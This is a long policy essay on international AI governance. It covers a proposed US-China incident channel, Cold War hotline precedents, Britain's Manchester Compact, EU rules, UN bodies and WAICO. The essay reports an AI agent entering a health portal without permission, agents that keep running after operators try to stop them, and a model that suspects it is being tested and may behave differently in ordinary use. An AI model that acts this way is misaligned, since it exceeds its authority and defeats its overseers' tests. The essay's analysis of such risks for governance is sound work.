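Supporters of limited agreements often cite the Cold War. A commentator quoted in China Daily notes that Washington and Moscow worked together to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely, and calls such cooperation "responsible self-protection". Two US-Soviet agreements from that period resemble what the United States and China are now attempting.

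During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between the American and Soviet leaders took many hours to arrive, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had his last major message read out on Moscow radio to save time. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum that set up a direct link for emergencies, soon known as the hotline. An annex specified teletype machines for sending typed text, a cable circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each government had to keep its own end running continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government, but neither had to send anything.

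The hotline had its first serious test in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the US and Soviet leaders exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that US aircraft were heading there only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have suspected a hostile purpose. But a hotline does not ensure that messages are truthful. When President Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter publicly called the reply false. The other side may also refuse to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

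The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 went further and regulated conduct. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and harassing each other, and some had collided. The agreement required both navies to stay clear of each other's formations and banned simulated attacks. Ships on surveillance had to keep far enough away not to endanger the vessels they watched. Each side would normally give three to five days' warning of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés passed on reports of incidents, and the two sides met every year to review how the rules were working.

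US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Warmer relations may explain part of the decline, but the meetings continued after relations worsened again, which suggests that both navies found them useful. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or settle disputes over territorial waters. It covered only the high seas, and in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in a part of the Black Sea that Moscow claimed as its territory.

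These cases offer less support for the claim that small agreements lead to large ones. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks after the hotline memorandum. Washington and Moscow signed their first limits on strategic nuclear weapons the day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Those intervals are too short for habits formed under the small agreement to have contributed much to the large one. More likely, the same fear of war and the same political opening produced both agreements in each case.

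### What an incident channel needs

Neither text from September 2026 has the practical detail of the 1963 annex. The channel needs a definition of an incident, a deadline, a named office in each country, and domestic rules for getting the facts to that office.

It is hard to define which incidents the two countries should report to each other. Requiring proven serious harm would exclude cases like the Medicare breach and delay other warnings until they were too late to help. But if the countries had to report every surprising act by an AI agent, officials would receive more reports than they could read. One workable rule would require a report whenever an AI system enters a network in the other country without permission or keeps running after its operator tries to stop it. Each country should also be able to use the channel to ask questions, since the affected state may detect an intrusion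 before the source state knows about it.

A named contact office could prevent delays like the one in Australia, where OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public. The problem would be larger with China. According to Lee and Hedlin, the bodies that share oversight of AI there include the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, and the main planning agency. An American duty officer would need to know which of them would respond at night.

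Suppose OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese health portal in June 2026, with the same delays as in Australia. The top of the Chinese government would have learned of the breach after 93 days. A perfect line of communication between the two governments could have shortened only the last nine, because the first 84 would have passed before the company wrote to anyone. For up to 55 of those 84 days, the company would not even have known of the breach. A deadline therefore has to begin when the company discovers an incident, since one that begins when a government learns of it achieves little, and the company has to be actively looking for incidents.

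Lee and Hedlin's main objection, written in the month after the Washington summit, is that neither country's leading AI companies currently provide the information that a channel would need. The United States has no federal duty to report. Some states have passed reporting laws, but two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises that six technology companies signed in September, commits them to find and fix safety problems but sets no deadlines and does not require reports to regulators. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator and cannot enforce them. The main federal testing body has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's institute.

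China has the opposite difficulty. Its government has wide authority over technology companies, and its internet regulator recently required safety tests, traceable models and safeguards against loss of control. But China has no single specialised body for AI safety, and some of the agencies in charge lack technical skill, so they may not know what to ask companies. Many of the people with that skill work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or inspect its internal records.

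A channel could mislead governments that trust it too much. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that China detects 100 intrusions by American AI agents, of which 50 are accidents and 50 are deliberate attacks. Washington explains 45 of the accidents and falsely describes 15 of the attacks as accidents. Then 15 of its 60 explanations are false, and 35 of the 40 unexplained intrusions are attacks, so Chinese officials could reasonably treat silence as a sign of hostility. But if American companies tell Washington about only 10 of the accidents in time, the other 40 also go unexplained. Attacks then make up 35 of the 75 unexplained intrusions, and officials who still took silence to mean an attack would be wrong more than half the time.

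Lee and Hedlin want the United States to require testing of frontier models and to have an industry body or government agency choose and pay the companies' auditors. They want China to divide the work clearly, with the internet regulator setting the form of reports and technical bodies developing the tests. Their objection applies most to accidents that only a company can see. It applies less when an affected state has detected an intrusion, because the other government can then ask the company a specific question about it. The two governments could open a channel for such questions now and add a duty to warn each other unprompted once their domestic rules support one.

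### Talking while chip rules tighten

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. China has pressed for looser chip controls throughout the year, and Xi said in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Sceptics can fairly ask why Beijing would report its failures to a government that is trying to slow Chinese developers.

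One reply, from Fudan University in Shanghai, is that both governments still see practical value in communicating about AI, even though neither has eased its rivalry over chips and frontier models. The events of November partly support this. The presidents met despite the new rules, and both spoke of keeping AI under human control. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the disputes over chips as unresolved, and holding a friendly meeting is easier than admitting that a Chinese or American system has escaped.

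The reply is strongest for accident warnings. A country that has lost control of an agent wants its rival to know that the intrusion was unintended, regardless of which chips it can buy. The reply is weaker for the exchange of testing methods that Bessent hopes for. A test of whether a model can attack a power grid also reveals to the other side how capable the model is. Good tests also require computing power, and Lee and Hedlin say that Chinese companies, evaluators and government agencies don't have enough. Tighter chip rules could therefore leave less computing power for the people whose findings the United States wants, especially if Chinese companies use what remains for their own products first.

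Bessent's explanation of why the talks are possible creates another difficulty. He said in May that the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China because it was ahead, and doubted that they would happen if China led by as much. In November he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official could conclude that Washington values the dialogue only while the United States is ahead. An incident channel should continue even if the lead changes, because the country that falls behind will have at least as much reason to fear that an accident will be misread.

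## The case for common standards set by a coalition of states

An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. Most countries are in a similar position, because frontier models can harm them but they have no frontier developers to regulate and no part in talks between the two leading powers. Supporters of a coalition want these countries to join with any others that are willing and agree now on how to test advanced models and report incidents. Companies that want to sell in the coalition's markets would have to meet its standards. Other governments could then adopt the standards easily, since their own companies would already comply and would prefer one set of rules to several.

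A coalition can set common standards without waiting for the most reluctant government, and no state has to give up a lead in AI. This approach suits coordination problems, such as incident reporting, better than races between countries, because the racing countries can decline to join.

Britain has the strongest claim to lead such a group. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then its technology secretary, promised to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She said many countries wanted to learn from the AI Security Institute, which had just evaluated Anthropic's Mythos model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute as a blueprint for other governments, including the Trump administration, which was then considering its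 own rules for vetting models.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global principles and standards, as klaipeda.diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reported. He had already told reporters that Britain's ties with the European Union, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and gave it four safeguards. He wants G20 leaders to agree to it at their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

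The table lists the safeguards that the Prime Minister's Office published in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), alongside some of the questions they leave open.

| Safeguard | British proposal | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Whether developers must limit how far AI builds its successors |
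| Transparency | Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | What counts as an incident, the deadline, and who receives the report |
| Independent checks | Outside experts can check how developers manage risks | Who chooses and pays the experts, and whether a bad result can stop a release |
| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Whether developers may still publish powerful models for anyone to download |

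The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed technical standards before the G20 summit in Miami, but its findings show how hard those standards will be to write. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the institute warned Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. When the institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Governments can therefore agree on how to run a test before anyone knows how reliably the results predict a model's behaviour outside it.

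No other government has yet agreed to the proposed Compact, as EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) points out. It is also unclear who would sign it. Burnham speaks of an agreement among the G20, which normally acts by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia, but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes the aim as a regulatory "coalition of the willing". Any text that Trump and Xi both accept would probably contain only weak requirements. A smaller group could agree on stricter ones, but would lack authority over most of the developers.

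Some British officials hope to get around this in two stages, according to enikos.gr, a Greek news site relaying Politico's reporting. Governments would start with technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and officials expect the United States, China or both to resist it. One person familiar with the preparations told Politico that Burnham's team had worked on the four principles over the weekend before he presented them. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed much more work.

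The timetable is also tight. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, but the leaders' negotiators usually settle the outline of a summit agreement between December and March. Andrew Strait, who worked at the institute until August, expects fully formed standards to take years.

Britain has also chosen to seek an international agreement before it writes its own AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) found no timetable for domestic legislation, although a parliamentary committee had called for it in September. Waiting spares British companies rules that may soon change, but it weakens Britain's influence because Britain is asking other states to accept a standard it does not yet enforce at home. The government cannot require developers to submit their models to the institute for testing, and Anthropic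 reportedly withheld its latest model in 2026, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*.

### What the safety institutes have done together

A coalition could build on the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The new name fits the network's work, since its members compare methods of measurement and have no power to license models.

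They have run three joint testing exercises. For the meeting in San Francisco, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages and whether it invented facts when answering from a text. The experts found that small differences in method could change the results noticeably. Two competent laboratories could therefore give the same model different scores unless a standard specified details such as the wording of the questions and the grading method.

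In 2025 the members tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the grades given by AI systems sometimes differed from those of human reviewers. A country that relied on English tests and automatic grading could therefore miss dangers to its own people.

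In the third exercise, the members tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. They focused on how to run such tests and drew few conclusions about particular models. The participants named in their report came from every founding member except the United States.

None of these exercises determined whether a new frontier model was safe to release. The British and US institutes came closer in late 2024, when they jointly examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but the companies had volunteered the models. Pairs of countries have also continued to cooperate. Australia and Britain, for example, have agreed to share expertise, conduct joint research and support the network, according to an overview by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. This record is good evidence that willing states can agree on methods, but it provides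 little evidence about whether they could agree on what should happen to a model that fails.

### Market rules

The European Union has gone furthest in making standards enforceable. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

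A code of practice published in July 2025 turns these duties into specific steps. The code sets the reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, while Article 55 itself requires only that developers report "without undue delay". Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the code or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories.

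A company is more likely to comply with a rule if it earns more in the market the rule covers. Suppose a developer earns 100 worldwide, including 20 from the EU. If testing and reporting cost 2, it will comply to keep the 20. If a rule would force it to delay a model everywhere at a cost of 30, it will do better to leave. But if other countries where it earns another 15 adopt the same rule, leaving would cost 35, and the developer would accept the delay. A coalition can therefore demand more than its members could separately, but not more than its combined market is worth to the company.

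EU rules can also protect people elsewhere. A developer that has tested a model for the EU has little reason to repeat or discard that work for other markets. However, it can offer different versions in different places, or not release a model in some places at all. In 2024 Meta withheld its models that handle images as well as text from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. Signatories of the code promise to assess risks throughout development, but the gap that allowed the Medicare breach remains at least partly open.

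### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to put pressure on governments as well as companies. States would set up an International AI Organization to agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI. The organisation would check whether each country had adopted and enforced suitable rules. It would certify the country as a whole and leave the inspection of individual companies to national regulators.

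Participating states would enforce certification through trade restrictions. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries and refuse to export specialised AI chips and other important inputs to those countries. A government that wanted to sell its products or buy advanced chips would need to regulate its developers properly, even if it cared little about the risk.

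Certifying countries is more practical than certifying products, because a customs officer can usually tell which country a car came from but not whether an engineer used a dangerous model to design it. National regulators would also keep control of inspections, which governments would accept more readily than foreign inspectors in their data centres. Trager and colleagues point to civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and other governments can restrict flights from countries that fall short.

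However, the penalty could be far out of proportion to the offence. If a country with hundreds of exporters lost its certificate because it had failed to supervise one AI company, all those exporters could suffer. That gives the government a strong motive to act, but it also gives certifiers a motive to overlook failures in large economies. Barrett's point about severe penalties applies here too, because importing countries would pay more for goods or lose access to them. Customs officers would also not see AI services delivered over the internet, so regulators would have to block those services or punish companies that used them.

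Supporters can point to some useful suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with those chips. But The National reports opposition in the Netherlands to a new American measure that would further limit China's access to chip technology. If restricting sales to China is already contentious there, restricting sales to an uncertified United States would be much harder.

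### How finance made non-binding rules effective

Burnham compares his plan to Britain's role in the financial crisis, when it "brought together the world's leading economies", as he put it in a statement quoted by The Business Times. Britain hosted the G20 leaders in London in April 2009. They pledged $1.1 trillion for the world economy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), and set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial rules. Few of their promises were binding, but their political support mattered because specialist bodies had already spent decades working out what governments should do.

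The central bank governors of ten large economies created one of those bodies, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in response to a bank failure that crossed borders. In June 1974 German regulators closed Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, after it had received German marks from other banks but before it had paid them the dollars it owed in New York. In 1988 the committee agreed that international banks should hold capital (shareholders' money and similar funds that can absorb losses) equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. The agreement had no legal force, but members wrote it into their own laws, and eventually more than 100 countries adopted it.

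Market access helped to produce that agreement. In January 1987 British and American regulators announced a joint capital standard. Japanese and continental European banks needed to do business in London and New York, and their governments wanted a say in the rules those banks would face. By the end of the year the whole committee had a joint proposal. This is the best precedent for a coalition that starts small and draws others in, but Britain and the United States controlled the world's main financial centres.

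The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, puts more direct pressure on outsiders. It publishes 40 recommendations, and teams from other countries assess how well each government follows them. Countries that have serious weaknesses but promise to fix them go on its grey list. It puts the countries it considers most dangerous on a blacklist and asks governments to take measures against them. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, although the task force has only about 40 members.

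In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the grey list. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and a machine-learning method to select which other influences on investment to control for. Part of the fall may have other causes, because listed countries often have problems that deter investors anyway, and no statistical method can fully control for them.

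Even half that loss would matter to a finance minister. The task force put Pakistan on the grey list in 2018 and removed it in 2022, after the government completed 34 agreed actions. Foreign banks do much of the enforcement without being told to, because they fear fines and extra checks if they deal with a listed country. This largely avoids the problem Barrett saw with severe penalties, because a bank protects itself by dropping a risky customer.

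### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has no private enforcers comparable to banks, which charge more to deal with grey-listed countries. A hospital that buys a cheap model from an uncertified developer saves money, and the harm may fall on somebody else. Governments could change that by making buyers liable for accidents or by requiring certified models in public contracts. Insurers might then act as banks do and charge more to cover the use of uncertified models.

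Bank regulators could calculate a capital ratio even if they disagreed about the risk weights, but nothing similar exists for the chance that a model will escape its operator's control. Even a measurable standard can give false comfort. In June 2007 British regulators approved Northern Rock's use of newer Basel rules that lowered its capital requirement, and the bank then raised its dividend. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The rules did not adequately cover whether a bank could keep borrowing from day to day. An AI standard that covered dangerous knowledge but not a model's ability to hide its behaviour could fail in the same way.

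The absence of the United States would do more damage than either problem. New York's banks made the Basel standard hard to avoid, and access to dollars gives the task force's lists much of their power. Britain and the EU have since found it hard to go ahead alone. In January 2025 British regulators postponed the latest Basel rules by a year, partly because they did not know what the United States would do, and the EU has delayed part of the package. Governments that hesitate to burden their banks without American participation will probably hesitate to burden their AI companies too.

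Trump has dismissed international guardrails, writing that AI needs only a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In August 2025 he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Five US companies control about 70% of global AI computing power, as Reuters noted, so a coalition that excluded American models would struggle to replace them. The G20 accounts for 85% of world GDP, but that falls to a little over 40% without the United States and China. The remaining countries are still a valuable market, and US companies accept EU duties to sell in the EU. A coalition of these countries could probably require testing and prompt reports, but could not force a long delay on a company that believed it could gain a decisive lead.

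China's absence would also weaken the approach because Chinese companies publish many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run. A coalition can fine a Chinese company that sells a service in its markets, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. American officials could also cite China's absence as a reason not to join. Marr, in *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause*, argues that the plan needs the United States and then China as well, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that Britain needs both. Asked whether Britain could bring the two countries together on AI, Burnham said it "feels challenging" but that governments had to try, according to Hornung (2026), in *Burnham*.

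Incident reporting depends less on a US or Chinese signature than any other part of the Compact. Coalition members could settle the practical details that the US-China channel still lacks and require reports from every developer that sells to them. The United States and China could then use the coalition's definition of an incident without joining the coalition.

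## The case for bodies open to every state

A coalition's standards would in practice reach many countries that had no part in writing them. Supporters of universal bodies want every state to take part from the start. They argue that frontier AI can harm any country, that rules made by a few lack the consent of the rest, and that excluded countries may host the activities that others forbid.

### Why include states that build no frontier models

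Very few countries take part in frontier development. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions outside the United States and China produced 13 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Yet the panel considers poorer countries especially vulnerable to misuse, because they have less capacity to limit the damage. The UN's trade and development agency found that 118 countries, about three-fifths of the UN's members and mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

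The fairness argument is that people should have a say in decisions that could seriously harm them. If a model built in California helps criminals empty bank accounts in Zambia, the victims and their government will have had no say in how the company tested it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

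Restraint can also be unfair to latecomers. The countries with frontier models have already gained from them, so limiting every country equally could preserve their lead. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that the talks on the Global Digital Compact raised suspicions of another Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states kept their nuclear weapons and the other parties promised not to acquire any.

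A seat for every state is an imperfect way to give people a say. Equal votes would give Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 people, as much weight as India, and some governments do not represent their people at all. Countries also need expertise to have influence, and the UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, cannot assess the most capable models. These problems are better reasons to pay for training and independent advice than to leave a country out, since an excluded country would have neither expertise nor a vote.

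The leading states have a selfish reason to include the others. If a treaty set strict limits, a developer could train its models in a country that had not joined, just as shipowners have long registered vessels in countries with lighter rules. The danger is limited for now because only 10% of the computing power in the largest clusters lies outside the United States and China, but it will grow if more countries build large data centres.

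### The UN panel and dialogue

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue among governments. Neither can make rules, and both cover only non-military AI. Talks on autonomous weapons take place separately.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Two are from the United States, two from China and eight from African countries. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The UN General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy, much like the UN's climate panel. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

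The panel found, as Britain's AI Security Institute later did, that nobody can guarantee AI systems will follow instructions. Governments mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. The panel was less certain about how much AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons and how it affects jobs. Employment had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but Danish data showed almost no effect.

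Governments therefore face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma", in which they can act now on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. Guterres, who is free to recommend policy, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). The panel came close to a recommendation when it described a UN-based platform as a promising option for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. Such a platform would give a larger role to the UN, which created the panel, and that is a reason to judge the suggestion separately from the scientific findings.

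The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all UN members, first met in Geneva in July 2026. Experts at a later discussion, summarised in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), disagreed about how much it had achieved. More than one saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape AI governance, while others found the Dialogue's talks abstract. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in May 2027, although the panel has a three-year mandate.

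### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has started a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, with the aims of promoting cooperation and global governance and ensuring that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua mentions no voting rules, inspections or limits on development, so WAICO looks more like a forum for cooperation than a regulator.

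The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI, apparently with American export controls in mind. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, but WAICO is not a UN body.

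Experts at the Brookings discussion noted that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and saw it as more about appearances than clear commitments. One suggested that China had done more for other countries' capacity through the open-weight models its companies publish than through diplomacy. WAICO is only a few months old, which is too soon to judge it, but the small number of African signatories is awkward for a body that Xi presents as an answer to the global South.

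### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on AI with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Parties must ensure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with measures that reflect how severe and likely the harm is. They report to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations but cannot fine anyone.

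The exemptions exclude much of what matters for frontier risk from the convention. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when its agent entered the Medicare portal, so Australia would first have had to show that the testing could interfere with one of these.

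The convention covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks by other means. A government could therefore join without applying those obligations to its frontier developers.

Signing the convention does not bind a state to carry it out. The convention enters into force, and begins to bind those that have ratified it, about three months after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. The EU, the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel have all signed, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. The European Parliament backed EU membership by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but the EU's Council still had to give final approval, the Ukrainian site Sud.ua reported. North Macedonia signed before checking what it would need to change in its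 own laws, according to the news site Meta.mk. The United States signed under Biden, and Trump's opposition to binding AI rules makes ratification unlikely while he is president.

The convention is also less open than the UN bodies. Countries outside Europe can join, but those that did not take part in the negotiations need an invitation.

### What shared science has settled

Governments can share an assessment of the risks without agreeing on rules. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, began with a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. The report groups the risks into misuse, malfunctions and society-wide effects. Experts at the Brookings discussion saw the report's concerns converging with those of the UN panel, particularly on biological threats, disruption to jobs and weak testing before release. The report does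 not settle how likely people are to lose control of AI, and it makes no policy recommendations.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) concerns what researchers should work on next. It followed a meeting in Singapore in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They agreed on the need for tests that still work when a model recognises them, safeguards that survive when someone retrains an open-weight model, and better preparation for harm that is not prevented. They also set out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

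Bengio and colleagues argue that rivals can share much of this research with little or no loss of competitive advantage. That is plausible for a method of interrupting an agent, but less so for a test of hacking ability, which could help a rival measure its own weapons. They also say that practical thresholds for unacceptable risk and clear red lines for loss of control still need research. A treaty that stopped development at a dangerous capability would need both.

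Bengio helped lead all three assessments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. But the range of contributors makes it hard for any government to dismiss the assessments as one country's view.

The International AI Safety Report seems to have influenced domestic law, although neither it nor the Singapore Consensus has led to an international rule so far. Experts at the Brookings discussion said that the reporting provisions in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, drew partly on the report, and that the report's risk categories appear in Chinese AI law. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, so any influence on it came from the report's first edition. Shared categories would make Californian and Chinese incident reports easier to compare, even if the two governments required action at different levels of risk.

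### Loss of control and exclusion

In consultations for the UN dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first, according to Brookings. Capacity-building means giving countries the skills, data and computing power to develop and oversee AI themselves. Some governments worry about losing control of systems that nobody can contain, while others worry about being excluded if they depend on foreign models that another state can withdraw.

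Richer countries also fear exclusion. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, many members of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

These fears conflict directly over open-weight models. The United Nations panel points out that a country can run such a model without sending sensitive data abroad, and that the developer cannot revoke access. For the same reason, the developer cannot monitor or stop misuse. A ban on publishing powerful models would reassure governments worried about misuse but confirm the suspicions of those worried about losing access.

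The two groups have more in common on testing. The safety institutes' joint exercises had already shown that how well safeguards work varies by language. Translation errors can be dangerous too. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Paying for testers in such countries would make models safer and more useful there.

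A bargain could address both fears. Suppose a small state would earn 5 by hosting a data centre for a developer escaping stricter rules, and its share of the added risk would be 1, leaving a net gain of 4. An offer of computing power and training worth more than 4, on condition that the state applied the stricter rules, would leave it better off refusing the developer. Without that condition, the state could accept the aid and still host the developer. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes a UN-centred system that would deal with safety and equal access together.

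### Weak terms and rival bodies

Critics object that universal bodies settle on the least demanding terms. Suppose the shortest deadlines five states would accept for reporting an incident are 2, 5, 15, 30 and 90 days. All five could agree on nothing shorter than 90 days, but the first three alone could agree on 15. The Council of Europe convention shows this effect, since it leaves the treatment of private companies to each party even though fewer than 60 parties negotiated it.

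Supporters can reply that a weak rule for everyone may do more good than a strict rule for a few. For Barrett's weakest-link problems, even a 90-day deadline would help if the least careful country previously had no deadline. The three stricter states could also keep their 15-day deadline among themselves. This arrangement works if governments treat the universal rule as a minimum, but companies in the stricter states would have an incentive to argue that meeting the universal rule is enough.

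Universal bodies can also vote instead of waiting for consensus, as the General Assembly did when it appointed the panel over American opposition. But votes cannot make the United States restrain its developers. Experts at the Brookings discussion expected the General Assembly to achieve little of substance in September 2026 unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. That month's agreement on an incident channel came from Xi's visit to Washington instead. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was coordinating existing institutions.

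The other main objection is that rival bodies will fragment international AI governance. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June summit, a few weeks before WAICO was founded. Several experts feared that the two bodies would encourage governments to see AI governance as a contest between two camps. They also thought that the United States and China might develop separate standards for AI agents. Companies would then pay for two sets of tests, and an incident that one camp had to report might go unreported in the other.

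However, the camps overlap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Smaller states may gain if China and the United States compete to offer them training and technology. Rival bodies can also use the same evidence. The World Internet Conference experts want governments to coordinate their safety evaluations so that others can compare and review the results. Governments could do this without joining the same organisation. Limiting development through rival bodies is harder, because a developer turned away by one body's members could look for a host among the other body's members.

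## The case for joint arrangements among AI companies

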